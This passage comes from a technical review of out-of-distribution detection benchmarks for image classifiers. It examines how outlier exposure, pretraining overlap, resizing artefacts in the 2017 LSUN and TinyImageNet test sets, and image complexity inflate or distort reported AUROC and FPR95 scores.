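$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[y_j \neq y_i].$$

The index is the average over all images. On raw pixels, it was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. Averaged over three detectors, 3% of the held-out Fashion-MNIST categories and 43% of the CIFAR-10 ones had an AUROC below 50%. Reversing the score would help with some categories and hurt with others, and there is no way to know in advance which kind a deployed system will receive.

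The index is only a rough guide. Ascárate and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. This hardly changed Fashion-MNIST's index (0.23), but it raised the share of categories below 50% to 23%.

Balachandran tried this index on the 52 settings, and it separated leaks from clean settings with an AUROC of 52%, about chance. The new test's score reached 99.5%. A class the network has trained on forms its own cluster, so most of an example's neighbours share its label, and the index is low whether or not the fit set includes the class. Once the tester has removed the class, the index is still useful for judging whether a split makes sense.

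### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure puts OOD images into training deliberately. The network learns to classify ID images as usual and to spread its softmax shares evenly on the outliers. For an ID image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'),$$

where $K$ is the number of ID categories and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every category gets a share of $1/K$.

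The training outliers and the OOD test images must come from different categories, or the test only measures whether the network can recognise outliers it was trained on. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K categories that are not in TinyImageNet. They used WordNet to remove 203 related to CIFAR's categories, which left 597. The table shows the AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as ID. Rotation prediction uses no outliers and trains the network to recognise how far an image is turned.

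| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 76.4% | 88.4% |

Outlier exposure has the best near score of any method in the comparison but scores 7 points below rotation prediction on the far group. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near score to the similarity between the outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near sets. The outliers and TinyImageNet share no categories, but both come from ImageNet and must be shrunk to the size of CIFAR's images.

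Outlier exposure averages 88.3% on the two near sets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. MSP scores about 78% on CIFAR-10. If outlier exposure scores about the same there, its score on TinyImageNet must be about 98%. That would fit the explanation, although the average alone can't confirm it.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tests the explanation by measuring distances between features. For each of $N$ OOD test images with features $z_i$, it finds the $m$ nearest training outliers, with features $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{im}$, and averages the distances:

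$$\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d(z_i, a_{ik}).$$

Detection got worse as this distance grew, and the same was true with a second measure of distance. With 300,000 random images as outliers, outlier exposure raised MSP's average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6% over six OOD sets. Using 15 million YFCC photographs as outliers gave worse results on the same kind of test. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation alone because the ID data and the method stayed the same.

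With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, the benefit mostly disappeared. The table shows the maximum-logit detector's AUROC on the easy and hard categories of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Training outliers | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Places | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| YFCC | 79.4% | 72.6% |

For the benchmark's bird species, both sets of outliers made detection worse. Scenes and general photographs are poor examples of an unfamiliar bird.

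Training on outliers that resemble the test images can be legitimate. A factory that knows which foreign objects tend to fall onto its conveyor belt should train on them. But the resulting score applies to those objects and is little evidence of how well the detector handles unexpected ones.

Separate lists of categories may not prevent overlap either. For ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues use the other 800 ImageNet-1K categories as training outliers and include SSB-hard among the test sets. About two-fifths of SSB-hard's images show an ImageNet-1K category, and most of those categories are presumably among the 800. Even so, outlier exposure raised the near score only from 83.3% to 84.8%.

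### Test images used for tuning or training

Tuning on the OOD test images favours detectors with adjustable settings over those without any, such as MSP. It raised ODIN's score by 15 points in the experiment by Tajwar and colleagues. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that ReAct's best cut-off differs between OOD datasets, so a tester who picks the best value for each one would exaggerate its performance. In one comparison, the paper instead averages ReAct's results over five cut-offs.

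A few images from the test categories can raise the AUROC. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and added a simple classifier for the 100 ID categories and CIFAR-10's ten. They scored each image by the total probability of the ID categories. With one example of each CIFAR-10 category, ten images in all, the AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 96.2% for Mahalanobis without them. They present this as a method for teams that have collected some out-of-distribution images. It shouldn't be ranked with detectors that have seen none.

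### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

The network that scored 96.2% had already trained on ImageNet-21K, whose categories include aeroplanes, cars, cats, dogs and most of the other categories in CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues then trained it further on CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set. The previous best AUROC was about 85%. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they scored about 96%.

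Exposure to the categories can't explain the whole gain. A ResNet pretrained on the same collection scored only 81.7%, and a larger one scored 90.1%. Labels in pretraining seem to help too. A transformer pretrained without labels scored 88.8%. One pretrained with labels scored 93.1%, even though its training was stopped early so that the two models had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Pretraining can help even when the pretraining data doesn't include the test categories. Fort and colleagues also used a benchmark of bacterial DNA in which the ID classes were discovered before 2011 and the OOD test classes after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the ID and validation classes, but not the OOD test classes, then trained it to classify the ID sequences. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. The change of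 architecture may account for part of the difference.

Pretraining on photographs probably improves the network's features in general, as well as familiarising it with particular categories, since it also helped with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K lacks. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) warns that OOD sets drawn from ImageNet-21K may inflate the scores of networks pretrained on it. The warning is reasonable, but the scores alone are not enough to determine the size of the inflation.

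### Detectors that use image captions

CLIP was trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, which probably include most everyday categories along with their names. Fort and colleagues tested it without any training on CIFAR. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 categories, it detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 69.5%. When they added the ten CIFAR-10 names as alternatives and used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. For images of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

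CLIP had learned the same information about the categories in both tests, so the gain came from specifying the unknown categories to the detector in advance, which is a form of outlier exposure without images.

Later detectors try to get this benefit without the test categories' names. NegLabel compares each image with the ID labels and with many words unlike them. *OODD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 99.5% for NegLabel on iNaturalist with ImageNet-1K as ID. MCM, which uses only the ID names, gets 94.6%.

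*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* lists MCM among the methods for which OOD images are "unseen" and OOD texts "unknown". Those terms describe what researchers add when they build the detector, not CLIP's pretraining data, which may include many of the test categories.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) show in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this exposure doesn't make every test easy. They built ImageNet-X by splitting ImageNet-1K into 500 ID and 500 OOD categories, with closely related categories on opposite sides of the split. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. The table compares AUROCs on ImageNet-X with those on the usual far sets for ImageNet-1K and with those on SSB-hard and NINCO together. CLIPN and NegPrompt, like NegLabel, use extra text to represent unknowns.

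| Detector | Usual far sets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 63.72% | 74.32% |
| NegLabel | 94.83% | 70.44% | 72.15% |
| CLIPN | 93.76% | 82.51% | 77.08% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 76.91% | 80.95% |

CLIP's training data almost certainly included both breeds of dog, but the model still has to identify the breed in a photograph and determine whether it is one of the ID labels. NegLabel is the best of the four on the usual far sets but the worst on ImageNet-X. Words unlike the ID labels probably help little when the OOD category is closely related to an ID category.

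Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors on satellite images, where the categories are types of building and land use, and all nine scored between 51% and 57%. Such images are probably rare in CLIP's training data, which could explain the low scores, but the categories are also hard to tell apart. Even after training on a few labelled examples per category, the best classifier was only about 40% accurate.

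Krumpl and colleagues photographed 444 kinds of small object, mostly food, in an industrial sorting machine. Their images are new, so they can't have been in CLIP's original training data, although other pictures of almonds and wheat certainly were. CLIP and other large networks had no clear advantage over smaller ones on the near and far sets. In one test, a small ResNet with the Gram-matrix detector accepted 90.6% of wood pellets as almonds at the threshold that accepted 95% of real almonds. The objects all have the same blue background and many have similar shapes, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the task more than gaps in pretraining.

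### What "unknown" should mean

For a classifier in use, the practical definition of an unknown category is one missing from its list of labels. An almond sorter has to reject a wood pellet whether or not its network saw wood pellets in pretraining. If pretraining makes the pellet easier to reject, that is a real advantage. Testers can also apply this definition, whereas they can rarely search hundreds of millions of captioned images for every trace of a category.

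Whether the test categories appeared in pretraining matters when someone claims that a detector can detect things nobody has seen before. A high score on cats and trucks is weak evidence that a network pretrained on both will detect a new disease. The bacterial benchmark comes closer to testing the claim because it splits the classes by date of discovery.

"Unknown" should therefore keep its label-based meaning, and evaluations should state separately what the pretraining data contained. Detectors are comparable only if they use the same pretrained network and the same information about the unknowns. Otherwise, readers may credit a new scoring method with gains that came from a larger training set or a helpful list of words.

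## How resizing and resolution give a dataset away

An OOD set that shares no category with the training data can still be easy to recognise by how its images were prepared. Testers have to shrink photographs to 32×32 pixels for a CIFAR classifier, and enlarge house numbers and handwritten digits to about 224×224 for an ImageNet classifier. Resizing changes fine detail, and the ID images have usually been processed differently, so a detector can separate the two datasets by graininess or blur.

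### False contrast in shrunken images

The quickest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. A more careful program averages each block first. Take a row of 16 pixels in which 0 is black and 1 is white:

0110 1001 0110 1001

Nearest-neighbour resizing can shrink the row to four pixels by keeping the first pixel of each group, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Averaging each group gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because every group has two black pixels and two white ones.

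The averaged row is grey, which is how the original row would look from a distance. The nearest-neighbour row has stripes that each stand for four original pixels, although no stripe in the original is wider than two. Detail too fine for the smaller image has turned into a coarser, false pattern, an effect called aliasing. The pattern also depends on which pixels the program keeps. If it starts from the second pixel instead of the first, the result is 1, 0, 1, 0, with black and white swapped.

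One way to measure the false contrast is to add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has three neighbouring pairs that each differ by 1, so its total is 3. The averaged row has a total of 0.

Bilinear interpolation, another common method, may or may not prevent aliasing, depending on the implementation. In its basic form it averages only the original pixels closest to each new position, which in the example are the middle two of each group. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the total is again 3. Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, averages over a wider area the more it shrinks the image. Its bilinear method would give the middle two pixels in the new row the values 0.375 and 0.625, which removes most of the false contrast. Two testers who both report "bilinear" resizing can therefore end up with images of very different sharpness.

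Photographs shrink in both width and height, so they lose a larger share of their pixels than a single row does. Nearest-neighbour resizing of a 256×256 photograph to 32×32 keeps one pixel in 64, which turns leaves, brickwork and fabric into speckle.

### Blur in enlarged images

Enlarging has the opposite effect, because the program has to fill in pixels it has no information about. If it enlarges a small image sevenfold by linear interpolation, a sharp edge with a 0 next to a 1 becomes a ramp about seven pixels long, on which neighbours differ by 1/7. The sum of squared differences across the edge falls from 1 to $7 \times (1/7)^2 = 1/7$. A photograph that was originally larger than 224×224 can have much sharper edges.

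Nearest-neighbour enlargement keeps edges sharp but turns every original pixel into a 7×7 square of a single colour. Ordinary photographs don't contain a regular grid of such squares, so this method also leaves an obvious cue.

In the first OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet-1K, a detector could have flagged the enlarged MNIST and SVHN images for their blur without responding to the digits.

### The resized test sets from 2017

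The best-known faulty test sets are the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN (a collection of 8,925 scene images) from the paper by Liang and colleagues that introduced ODIN. They describe the shrinking only as downsampling. They released the resized files, and many later researchers tested on them.

ODIN had a much lower false positive rate than MSP on these sets. With a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 3.8% on resized LSUN, compared with 33.6% for MSP. On resized TinyImageNet, it was 7.5%, compared with 40.8% for MSP.

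The same paper has some evidence that these scores depended on more than categories. Liang and colleagues measured how far each OOD set was from CIFAR-100 with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each dataset to their similarity across the two. It is calculated from distances between images, without category labels. ODIN tended to do better on the datasets that were farther away. Liang and colleagues concluded that detection is harder when the two sets of images are more alike, but this measure of likeness includes sharpness and colour as well as content.

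The cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN tended to be farther from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones. Cropping keeps the original pixels, so it causes no aliasing. But a 32×32 patch of a large photograph may show only a piece of wall or sky, whereas a CIFAR image usually shows a whole object. Liang and colleagues suggest that this lack of overall context explains the greater distance.

### A detector without a neural network

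Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images contained artificial noise, which they attributed to faulty resizing. To find out how much this noise gave away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image $x$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs of pixels. This is the total of squared differences from the example above, applied to a whole image. The smoothness score is the distance from the average total variation of the $M$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_M$:

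$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \Big|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|.$$

The detector uses only one number from the training data, the average total variation of its images. It gives a high score, meaning unfamiliar, to images that are much grainier or smoother than that average. It does not recognize what an image shows, such as a dog or a bedroom.

Tack and colleagues also made replacement sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), using a standard resizing function from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The table shows the smoothness score's AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

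| OOD set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Resized LSUN (2017) | 95.7% |
| Resized TinyImageNet (2017) | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 66.2% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1% |

On both 2017 sets, the smoothness score did better than the MSP of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had AUROCs of 90.7% on LSUN and 88.3% on TinyImageNet. With correct resizing, the smoothness score was close to chance. The 44.1% on LSUN (FIX) means these images tend to lie slightly closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10's own test images do.

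The replacement sets contain different photographs, so resizing was not the only change. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of the ten scene types, taken from LSUN's training set instead of its test set. ImageNet (FIX) comes from a 30-category subset of ImageNet, minus four categories that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliners and ambulances. But a new sample of the same ten scene types is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 50 points on LSUN.

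The 85.9% score on SVHN has a different cause. House-number images are simple, and simple images can be easy to detect even without poor resizing.

### What happened to real detectors

Tack and colleagues tested full detectors on the same sets. One detector uses a network trained to recognise how far an image has been turned and shifted. Their own detector, CSI, uses a network trained to match altered copies of the same image while treating rotated copies as different images. Neither needs category labels, unlike MSP. The table gives AUROCs for the 2017 set first and the replacement second.

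| Detector | LSUN | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 / 87.5 | 88.3 / 87.4 | 85.8 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 / 81.6 | 94.2 / 86.7 | 82.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 / 90.3 | 97.6 / 93.3 | 89.2 |

Rotation and shift prediction beat MSP on both 2017 sets but did worse than it on both replacements. CSI stayed ahead of MSP, but its lead on LSUN fell from 6.8 points to 2.8.

The replacements also change how "far" LSUN appears to be. For the rotation and shift detector, the 2017 version of LSUN was 10.5 points easier than CIFAR-100, a standard near set, while LSUN (FIX) was slightly harder. Much of the apparent distance between CIFAR-10's objects and LSUN's scenes may therefore have come from the resizing.

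### The same photographs resized four ways

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) ran the more direct test in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*. They shrank the 10,000 LSUN test images with four of Pillow's methods: nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos. Bicubic and Lanczos are more elaborate kinds of weighted averaging. The photographs, detectors and type of network (a ResNet-34) stayed the same, so only the resizing can explain differences along a row of the table below.

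AMP, the paper's own detector, compares each image with several randomly chosen training images, called anchors, and lowers the network's confidence if the predictions vary with the anchor. The table shows FPR95.

| ID dataset | Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
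| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.8% |

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the Gram-matrix detector wrongly accepts only 1.8% of the nearest-neighbour images but 46.2% of the bilinear ones. The energy score's error rate rises only from 28.6% to 34.5%, so the ranking of the two detectors reverses. With bicubic or Lanczos resizing, the Gram-matrix detector is the worst of the four tested.

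A likely reason is that the Gram-matrix detector uses the network's early layers, where graininess shows most directly, while the energy score uses only the logits. The energy score still depends on the resizing method, though. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its FPR95 rises by 32.5 points between nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing.

The three averaging methods give similar results, though some detectors with close scores change order. The main difference is between averaging and not averaging.

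This experiment also helps to settle which resizing method caused the aliasing in the 2017 test sets, which later papers disagree about. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that the older test sets used nearest-neighbour resizing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attribute the aliasing to linear interpolation. Anirudh and Thiagarajan also tested the Gram-matrix detector on the 2017 LSUN files, and its FPR95 was 1.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID and 38.6% with CIFAR-100, almost exactly the same as on their nearest-neighbour images. The match favours nearest-neighbour resizing, but basic bilinear interpolation, without Pillow's wider averaging, can cause the same aliasing.

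Wang and colleagues shrank their own test images with the Lanczos method, and ODIN did much worse on them than on the 2017 files. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a ResNet-34, ODIN's FPR95 on LSUN was 50.3%, compared with 33.2% for MSP. On the 2017 LSUN files, Anirudh and Thiagarajan report 17.9% for ODIN and 50.2% for MSP, also with a ResNet-34. The two papers used separately trained networks and possibly different ODIN settings, so resizing may be only part of the reason why the two methods' ranking reversed.

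### A score too good to be about categories

TinyImageNet adds a second problem, because some of its categories overlap with CIFAR-10's, including tabby, Persian and Egyptian cats and six breeds of dog. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 15% of its test images belong to CIFAR-10 categories.

With that much contamination, a detector that used only category would have an FPR95 of about 14% even if it classified every other image correctly. ODIN's FPR95 was 0.46%.

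Yang and colleagues also count exactly 1,207 overlapping images among the 10,000 in the revised version of the set, or 12%. With that figure the expected FPR95 is 11.5%, still far above ODIN's 0.46%, which means that ODIN accepted 46 images in 10,000. Even if all 46 had shown CIFAR-10 categories, they would have been less than 4% of about 1,200 overlapping images. ODIN must therefore have flagged nearly all of TinyImageNet's cats and dogs while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10's images, so it was separating the two collections largely regardless of category.

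LSUN is a cleaner test for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found only two images with CIFAR-10 categories among its 10,000, so category overlap can't explain the CIFAR-10 results in the interpolation experiment. They found 2,429 images with CIFAR-100 categories, so even a detector that identified categories perfectly would have an FPR95 of about 23% on that pairing.

### The SC-OOD benchmark

Yang and colleagues built a revised benchmark, SC-OOD (for "semantically coherent"), which labels each image as ID or OOD by what it shows. They moved OOD classes that match a training category to the ID side, along with individual images from the remaining classes that showed a training category, such as a dog sitting in a bucket. They also replaced nearest-neighbour resizing with bilinear resizing.

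On the revised TinyImageNet set, ODIN's FPR95 was 55.0% instead of 0.46%. Yang and colleagues had changed the resizing and also switched from TinyImageNet's test images to its validation images, which come with labels. An appendix to the paper separates these changes, and the table shows FPR95 after each one, with CIFAR-10 as ID.

| TinyImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
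| Test images, nearest-neighbour | 0.46% | 1.56% | 0.01% | 12.3% |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour | 14.3% | 22.8% | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Validation images, bilinear | 49.9% | 45.6% | 61.5% | 43.7% |
| Validation images, bilinear, relabelled | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 48.3% |

Unlike ODIN and the energy score, MCD and UDG used outlier images in training. MCD trains a network with two classifiers to give different predictions on outliers. UDG, which Yang and colleagues introduced, groups labelled and unlabelled images by similarity and treats unlabelled images as ID if nearly everything else in their group belongs to one training category. Its unlabelled images came from TinyImageNet's training set, so UDG was trained on images from the same categories and source as the OOD test images.

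The ranking of the four detectors reverses, with MCD falling from best to worst and UDG rising from worst to best. Only UDG started near the 14% expected of a detector that relies on category, perhaps because it is designed to recognise training categories among its unlabelled images. It finishes 2.3 points ahead of the energy score, a small lead for a method that trained on TinyImageNet.

Changing the resizing method accounted for 35.6 points of the 54.5-point increase in ODIN's FPR95, more than any other change. It also had the largest effect on UDG and, by a narrow margin, on the energy score. This part of the comparison uses the same validation images throughout, so it supports the LSUN result with a second set of photographs.

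The effect of switching from test to validation images is harder to interpret. Both sets come from TinyImageNet, and both rows use nearest-neighbour resizing, yet ODIN's FPR95 rose by almost 14 points and the energy score's by 21. The older test files may contain other artefacts that Yang and colleagues' resizing did not reproduce, but the table isn't enough to confirm this. MCD's FPR95 rose even more, from 0.01% to 59.1%. This could also be because MCD overfits to its training outliers and does poorly on other kinds of OOD image, as Yang and colleagues found in their other experiments.

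FPR95 rose by 4.6 to 7.1 points after relabelling, even though the cats and dogs a detector accepts no longer count as errors. The likely reason is the threshold. The ID side now has 11,207 images, so a detector that must accept 95% of them can reject only 560. If it gives low scores to many of the 1,207 newly added images, the threshold has to drop, and more OOD images get through. AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, changed by half a point or less for all four detectors.

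The classifier also affects the scores. With the DenseNet, ODIN had an AUROC of 88.8% on the revised TinyImageNet set. In a separate comparison with a ResNet-18, it had 79.7%, below MSP's 87.3%. Some of the differences between papers that test on "TinyImageNet" are therefore unrelated to resizing.

A method can do well on SC-OOD without using outlier images. Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested AMP, which uses none, on all six of the benchmark's OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its average FPR95 was 36.8%, about the same as UDG's 36.2%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the averages were 70.3% for AMP and 75.5% for UDG.

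### Larger images

These resizing experiments all use 32×32 images. ImageNet classifiers take larger ones, so testers don't have to discard as much detail, but differences in native resolution can still give a dataset away. Testers commonly resize a photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crop the centre. This shrinks a photograph whose shorter side is 2,048 pixels eightfold, but one whose shorter side is 512 pixels only twofold. The larger photograph suffers more aliasing if the program doesn't average pixels properly; if it does, the photograph loses more of its camera noise and may look cleaner.

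Resizing can also change how visible JPEG compression is. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each, which at low quality leaves smears and visible block edges. Shrinking a large photograph to an eighth of its width and height reduces each block to about one pixel and hides most of these marks, but an image saved near its final size keeps them. A network could therefore respond differently to two collections of the same kinds of object because the websites they came from stored the files differently.

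A change in sharpness alone can give an ImageNet classifier an AUROC as high as those on real far-OOD sets. Anirudh and Thiagarajan used ImageNet-1K's validation images as ID and blurred copies of them as OOD, so the categories were identical on both sides. At the strongest of five levels of blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 separated the two with an AUROC of 93.4%, a group of separately trained networks reached 95.5%, and AMP reached 99.1%. By comparison, MSP's average far-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5 was 85.2%, also with a ResNet-50.

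Anirudh and Thiagarajan treat the blurred images as OOD, so they count a high AUROC here as a success. If OOD is instead defined by category, the detector makes an error every time it flags a blurred image.

The result applies only loosely to ordinary test sets. Very strong blur makes objects hard to recognise, so the network may have lost confidence for that reason rather than because of the blur itself. Photo collections also usually differ in sharpness by much less than this. A direct test would take one set of photographs, vary only their original size or JPEG quality, and then prepare them all in the same way. The blur experiment did not do this, so it can't show how much of a detector's score on iNaturalist or OpenImage-O comes from how those collections store their images.

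### Researchers still use the 2017 files

OpenOOD v1.5 includes neither LSUN nor iSUN, but other recent comparisons, including Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's, still use one or both. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) test CIFAR-10 detectors on five sets, including resized LSUN and iSUN, but do not discuss resizing artefacts.

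Their new method, RecOE, trains on TinyImageNet images as outliers. It learns one set of main directions for ID image features and another for outlier features, and scores an image by which set describes it better. The table compares it with some of the other methods in the paper. Mahalanobis++ is Mahalanobis with all feature vectors first scaled to the same length, and GReg is a variant of outlier exposure. All figures are FPR95.

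| Method | Trained on outliers | Resized LSUN | iSUN | Places365 | Textures | Cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 53.60% | 56.79% | 60.77% | 59.27% | 30.55% |
| ODIN | No | 23.17% | 28.68% | 48.89% | 54.84% | 9.96% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 16.61% | 18.63% | 45.33% | 15.73% | 1.52% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.00% | 0.00% | 44.86% | 21.81% | 0.99% |
| GReg | Yes | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.18% | 22.28% | 0.00% |
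| RecOE | Yes | 0.62% | 0.78% | 8.27% | 11.32% | 0.82% |

LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes, so a detector that relied on category should perform about equally well on all three, and MSP roughly does. Outlier exposure and GReg, however, wrongly accept none of the resized LSUN and iSUN images but more than 40% of the Places365 images. Two other outlier-trained methods in the paper also have an FPR95 of 0.00% on both resized sets and about 58% on Places365.

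Fewer than 4% of Places365 images show a CIFAR-10 category, according to the count for SC-OOD. That is far too few to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the TinyImageNet outliers, which are also shrunk to 32×32, share low-level cues with the resized test sets. The networks may have learned to associate those cues with OOD images.

Resized LSUN and resized iSUN are two of the five test sets that Shen and colleagues average to compare methods. Over all five sets, outlier exposure has an average FPR95 of 13.5%, well ahead of Mahalanobis++ at 19.6%. Without the two resized sets, outlier exposure averages 22.6%, and Mahalanobis++, which never trained on outliers, does better at 20.9%. RecOE is the best method in the paper with or without them, but its lead over outlier exposure grows from about 9 points to about 16 when they are left out.

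## Whether detectors should be credited for cues other than category

Even after careful resizing, two datasets still differ in more than category. House numbers contain less detail than photographs of animals, handwritten digits sit on plain black backgrounds, and book reviews use different words from film reviews. A detector can respond to any of these differences without recognising an unfamiliar category. Researchers disagree about whether it deserves credit for that, and the answer depends on what people want a detector for.

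### Simple images and file size

Generative models show the effect of simplicity most clearly. Such a model learns from unlabelled images and can then compute how likely a new image is, so the obvious detector flags images with a low likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN, which it had not been trained on, than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and the SVHN images averaged 2.389. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

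The same problem occurred with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect disappeared when SVHN was the training set and CIFAR-10 the unknown one, so a researcher who tested the pair only in that direction would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

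In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the effect to image complexity. They estimated complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. They also averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged them back to full size. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

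Their remedy is to subtract one measure of size from another. In the convention used here, where a high score means familiar, the corrected score is

$$L(x) - b(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size of image $x$ in bits per dimension and $b(x)$ is the number of bits per dimension that the generative model needs. An image counts as familiar if the model encodes it much more efficiently than a general-purpose compressor does. The table shows the AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

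| Test images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (test images) | 56.4% | 61.8% |

Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with CIFAR-10's training images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images should have an AUROC of about 50%, but they reached 61.8%, so part of CIFAR-100's 73.6% probably reflects the images being new to the model rather than their categories. With another model, PixelCNN++, the corrected scores were 53.5% for CIFAR-100 and 51.4% for CIFAR-10's test images. That model could barely detect the new categories in CIFAR-100, although its corrected AUROC on SVHN was 92.9%.

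Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer another explanation, which a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 10 tails. But so many sequences have about 10 tails that nearly every real run is one of them, and 100 heads almost never happens. A very plain image may likewise have a high likelihood but little resemblance to a typical training image.

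The typicality explanation suggests flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. This worked on several of the difficult pairs, though Serrà and colleagues point out that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same type. The typicality and complexity explanations are compatible. Complexity describes which images get very high likelihoods, and typicality explains why a high likelihood doesn't necessarily mean that an image is familiar.

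*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model. It proposed a similar correction.

Complexity can also make a detector look better than it is, as it did for the smoothness score of Tack and colleagues on SVHN.

### Backgrounds and vocabulary

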